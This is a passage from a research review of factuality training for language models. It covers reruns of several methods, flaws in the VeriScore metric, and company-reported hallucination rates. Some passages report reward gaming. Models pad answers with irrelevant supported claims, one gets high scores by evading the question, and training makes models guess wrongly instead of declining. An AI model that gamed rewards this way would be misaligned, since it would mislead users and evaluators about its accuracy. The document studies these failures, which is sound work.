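Only two of the improvements on long answers were statistically significant. FAITH's precision on relevant claims improved, and F1 on relevant claims rose by 0.017 with Meta's reward.

FAITH's precision is high because its answers are very short. Its training answers come from question sets in which the right answer is a name, a date or a short phrase. After imitating them, the model wrote biographies averaging 3 words, down from 274, and reinforcement learning did not lengthen them. Asked about Henrike Solvander, such a model might reply "Swedish hydrologist" and stop. If VeriScore finds one supported claim there, precision is 100%, and if the model had guessed "Norwegian geologist" it would be 0%. FAITH's average precision is therefore roughly the rate at which the model's first guess about a person is right. The first fact is usually the easiest,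 and a three-word answer has no room for filler. The comparison is still fair because FAITH's developers present it as a general method, not only one for short questions.

The methods also changed how models handled short questions, sometimes for the worse. Before training with Meta's method, Llama declined 81% of 1,000 SimpleQA questions and answered 15% wrong. After training, it declined 41% and answered 53% wrong, while its correct answers rose from 3.4% to 5.2%. The FAITH model answered every question and got 95% wrong. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, accuracy fell by about 18 points with Meta's method and 25 with FAITH.

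With Meta's method, the model's results on short questions were almost the same before reinforcement learning as after it. The extra guessing therefore came from imitating 3,000 long answers, not from the reward. Training a model to write detailed answers can undo its tendency to decline questions.

### Was the training strong enough to reveal a gain?

If a method fails to beat the untrained model, either its reward favours the wrong thing or training didn't raise the reward much. Amatya and colleagues lean towards the first explanation, arguing that the rewards favour length, format or brevity over accuracy, but their own figures strongly support the second.

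Long or short answers from four of the trained models were scored with the reward each method is built on. The FLAME model scored slightly lower than the untrained model, the KnowRL model about the same, and the FactAlign model a little higher. The model trained with Meta's reward scored much higher, but only because the untrained model's answers fail the format check. During reinforcement learning, Meta's reward went from 0.704 in the first 80 steps to 0.718 in the last 80. Because the rewards barely moved, this test can't show much about what would happen if they rose as far as in the original experiments.

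FLAME was also at a disadvantage in the shared test. It is meant to train a model on its own answers to factual prompts, but Llama 3.1 8B was trained on answers that Llama 2 70B had written for the earlier repeat.

Amatya and colleagues trained each model only once, so they can't tell how much the results would vary between runs. They acknowledge that larger models, longer training or full fine-tuning might change the results, and that their run with Meta's reward used only a tenth of the training and so doesn't test the method itself. They also found that online and offline training performed alike, but neither changed precision or F1 by as much as three points beyond the imitation stage, so the experiment had little chance of detecting a difference between them.

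The shared test does show that a developer with one or two GPUs who follows these recipes with a small adapter shouldn't expect a large gain in accuracy. The model may also say "I don't know" less often.

### How measurement choices move the scores

The choice of measurement affected the scores more than the choice of training method.

About two-fifths of the long answers contained at least one filler claim. Removing credit for irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and 11 to 15 on general instructions. Some of the answers rewarded for accuracy were useless. One model was trained with Meta's precision term but no relevance bonus. When asked about the garden designer Diego Suarez, it replied that it had no information about him and described what garden designers do. That answer scored 0.93 out of 1 on the precision term. When asked about Rangi Te Kanawa, the model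 switched to the soprano Kiri Te Kanawa and scored 0.67.

The reward gives the model an incentive to pad, but it is unclear whether this short training run made it do so. The average biography contained 1.4 supported but irrelevant claims before training and 1.1 after training with Meta's full reward. In answers to general instructions, the count rose from 4.0 to 4.4.

VeriScore also gave credit for things that no reader would count as separate facts. It accepted bare song titles as claims, and it counted "was a community leader" twice for the same person because the list of claims included a slightly garbled copy.

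Amatya and colleagues rechecked the biographies using only each person's Wikipedia article. Precision fell by about 20 points for the models that wrote long answers, from 35.1% to 14.0% for the untrained one. Wikipedia supported only two-fifths of the claims that web search had supported. The models trained with FLAME and with Meta's reward also moved ahead of the untrained model, and the lead for Meta's reward was statistically significant. The conclusion that no method clearly beats the untrained model therefore depends partly on which source the verifier uses.

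In an earlier round of scoring, raising the claim budget, K, from 5 to 29 lowered the untrained model's F1 on the same biographies from 0.442 to 0.331. The model trained with Meta's precision term led by 0.016 to 0.032 over the same range. The significant gain of 0.017 in the main comparison disappears if K is 23 instead of 20, and K would have been 23 if the researchers had recalculated the median number of claims after adding one more model.

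Running VeriScore twice on the same answers produced identical lists of claims less than half the time. Regenerating the LongFact prompts in 2026 changed an unchanged model's absolute scores by about 19 points, so results on the new version can't be compared with results on the old one.

#### The 300-claim audit

Two of the researchers independently labelled 300 claims, 50 from each of the six models, without seeing the automatic verdicts. Both judged that 24 of these weren't claims. Where the two agreed on a label, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected.

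Suppose VeriScore accepts four of an answer's ten claims. At those rates, the evidence would support about 3.9 of the four and 2.1 of the other six, so the answer's precision would be 60% instead of 40%. The exact correction is uncertain because the researchers sampled equal numbers of each verdict and the rates leave out claims on which they disagreed. But VeriScore clearly underestimates precision, and this matters most to someone who uses its verdicts for training, because about one in three penalties would fall on a claim that the evidence supports.

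The relevance filter makes the same kind of mistake. It was right about 99% of the claims it kept but only 55% of those it removed, so the drops of 4 to 15 points overstate how much irrelevant material the answers contain. Errors like these also make real differences between models harder to detect, which is another reason the shared test doesn't prove that the methods do nothing.

### Reruns by rival researchers

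Researchers often retrain older methods as baselines for a new one. These reruns show whether the older methods' reported gains hold up in another lab, but they are less independent than they look because a team has more reason to tune its own method than a competitor's.

| Method repeated | Repeated in | Model | Measure | Before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore reward | Binary RAR paper | Qwen3-8B | Incorrect claims | 61.9% to 40.6% |
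| VeriScore reward | *Only Say What You Know* | Qwen3-8B | F1 at K | 65.6 to 65.2 |
| VeriScore reward | *Only Say What You Know* | Llama 3.1 8B | F1 at K | 61.5 to 68.0 |
| Binary RAR | *Only Say What You Know* | Qwen3-8B | F1 at K | 65.6 to 65.8 |
| Binary RAR | *Only Say What You Know* | Llama 3.1 8B | F1 at K | 61.5 to 68.1 |
| Tian and colleagues' pairs | Mask-DPO paper | Llama 3.1 8B | Precision | 30.3% to 38.0% |
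| Tian and colleagues' pairs | RLAC paper | Qwen3-4B | Precision | 61.9% to 77.5% |

The Llama results suggest that the shared test by Amatya and colleagues was too short to evaluate Meta's reward fairly. *Only Say What You Know* reports that a VeriScore reward raised Llama 3.1 8B's F1 on biographies by nearly 7 points, whereas Amatya and colleagues' run on the same model gained about 1 point.

The Qwen results are harder to reconcile. Binary RAR cut errors sharply on Qwen3-8B in its own paper, but F1 barely changed when the method was rerun on that model. The different measures don't fully explain this, because the original claim counts imply that F1 at 20 on biographies rose from 0.35 to 0.51, while F1 in the rerun was about 0.40 both before and after training. A more likely cause is the strength of the KL penalty, which Binary RAR's developers had to set separately for each model.

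*Think Through Uncertainty* also compares its method, CURE, with Meta's reward. It lists Meta's precision on biographies as 47.1%, the same figure Meta published, so this may be a quoted result rather than a new run.

Tian and colleagues' preference pairs have the best record so far, as two other laboratories have found gains with them on newer models. No outside group appears to have repeated CURE, calibration-aware generation, the trained critic in *RLAC*, Wang and colleagues' rubric reward, or Goodfire's probe rewards.

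### What companies report about deployed models

The companies behind the main chatbots publish their own error figures. Outsiders can't repeat many of the tests behind those figures, because the prompts come from private conversations.

OpenAI published unusually informative figures for GPT-5 in 2025. Its *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* compares four models that could search the web while answering.

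| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with a major error | Correct claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |
| GPT-5 main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| GPT-5 thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |

The last column shows whether a model became more accurate by saying less. GPT-5 thinking, which reasons before it answers, had about a third of o3's error rate and made nearly as many correct claims. GPT-5 main was a smaller improvement over GPT-4o and lost more detail.

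These percentages can't be compared directly with results from later tests. According to the news site Aigazine, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2 gives GPT-5 thinking an error rate of 1.1% per claim, compared with 4.5% earlier, but reports a major error in 7.3% of its responses, compared with 4.8% earlier. GPT-5.2 thinking scored 0.8% and 5.8%. Most of the difference between the 4.5% in the 2025 chart and the new model's 0.8% therefore comes from the change of test.

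#### Conversations that users flagged

More recent tests use conversations in which ChatGPT users reported a factual error. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) measures whether a new response contains any error and whether it repeats the one the user reported. OpenAI found that Astra made substantially fewer errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, especially at the fastest settings with the least reasoning. It warns that error rates on these prompts are much higher than in ordinary use.

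Selecting prompts this way also makes it harder to compare models. Earlier models failed on these prompts, so a new model with the same overall accuracy but different weak spots would look better than they do. The second measure is especially vulnerable to this problem.

Other announcements give only relative improvements. *Public evidence library*, a catalogue of claims about AI, records that OpenAI reported 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims for GPT-5.5 Instant than for GPT-5.3 Instant on questions about medicine, law and finance, and 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims on flagged conversations. The size of the improvement depended on the prompts. Van Weelie (2026), in *OpenAI updates GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna*, reports that the August update of GPT-5.6 Sol gave about 68% fewer responses with at least one error than GPT-5.5 Instant. These figures should not be multiplied together to estimate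 progress over a year, because some count claims and others count responses.

In October 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Terra* announced "a significant step up on factuality" for a cheaper model. *OpenAI presenta GPT-6.1 Terra, con mejor comprensión visual y menos errores factuales* (2026), an article on the Peruvian news site Crónica Viva, gives an error rate of 16.7% on an internal test, down from 53.6% for GPT-5.6 Terra. Both models used little reasoning. Astra's advantage had been largest in that setting, so the gap may be narrower when the models reason for longer. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a test of the new Terra on flagged conversations. If the internal test used such prompts, that would explain the older model's high error rate.

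The rate may also be high because of what is being counted. If it is the share of responses with at least one error, and a typical response makes ten independent claims, a rate of 53.6% would mean that about 7.4% of claims are wrong, and 16.7% would mean about 1.8%.

#### A hallucination rate that measures something else

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists an "internal hallucination benchmark" on which Astra scored 4.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 12.2%. The benchmark probably measures false statements about the model's own abilities rather than about the world. It appears among the alignment tests, and the text describes a "capability-hallucination" evaluation in which Astra was three times less likely to misstate what it can do, which is close to the ratio between the two scores.

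Forlini (2026) found in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* that the published figure for Astra changed from 4.2% to 2% and back within about a day. OpenAI told her that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points between runs and versions of a model. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy complained that the system card gives "barely any details" about the test, not even the number of items.

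Anthropic also tests related kinds of honesty. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a digest of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model scored 80.0% on rejecting false premises and 95.4% on not asserting things it believes to be false when put under pressure. A third test checks whether the model invents tools or pretends to have read missing documents. None of the three counts errors in a long answer. Google's FACTS Leaderboard scores models on recall from memory and faithfulness to a document, but these scores are not rates of false claims either.

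#### What the companies say about training

OpenAI argued in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that standard training and evaluation reward guessing, but it has published much less about what it does to correct this in its products. In the Astra system card, OpenAI says reinforcement learning teaches its models to try different strategies and recognise their mistakes. The card's sections on training and hallucinations mention no factual verifier, preference pairs or abstention labels.

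OpenAI seems to take padding seriously. It says in the launch announcement that it trained Astra to include only the context that matters in professional documents. It also corrects its health scores for length, because a longer answer has more chances to satisfy a checklist. On HealthBench Professional, a test based on clinicians' work, each 500 characters beyond 2,000 lowered the score by 1.47 points. Astra's answers averaged 3,185 characters, which reduced its score from 68.2 to 64.7. OpenAI doesn't state in the system card whether it applies a similar penalty during training.

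Without such details, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of Astra's lower error rate comes from factuality training rather than from more knowledge, longer reasoning or better use of search.
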